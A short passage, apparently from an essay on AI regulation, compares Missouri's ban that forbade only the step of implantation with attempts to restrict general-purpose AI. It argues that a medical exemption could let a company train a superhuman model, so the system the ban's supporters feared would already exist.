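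Opponents in Missouri nearly defeated a popular ban by focusing on a technique that the accepted and rejected uses shared. With general-purpose AI, both uses would depend on the same system. Missouri's amendment could still forbid a further step, implantation, but once a company had trained a superhuman model under a medical exemption, the system that supporters of the ban feared would already exist.
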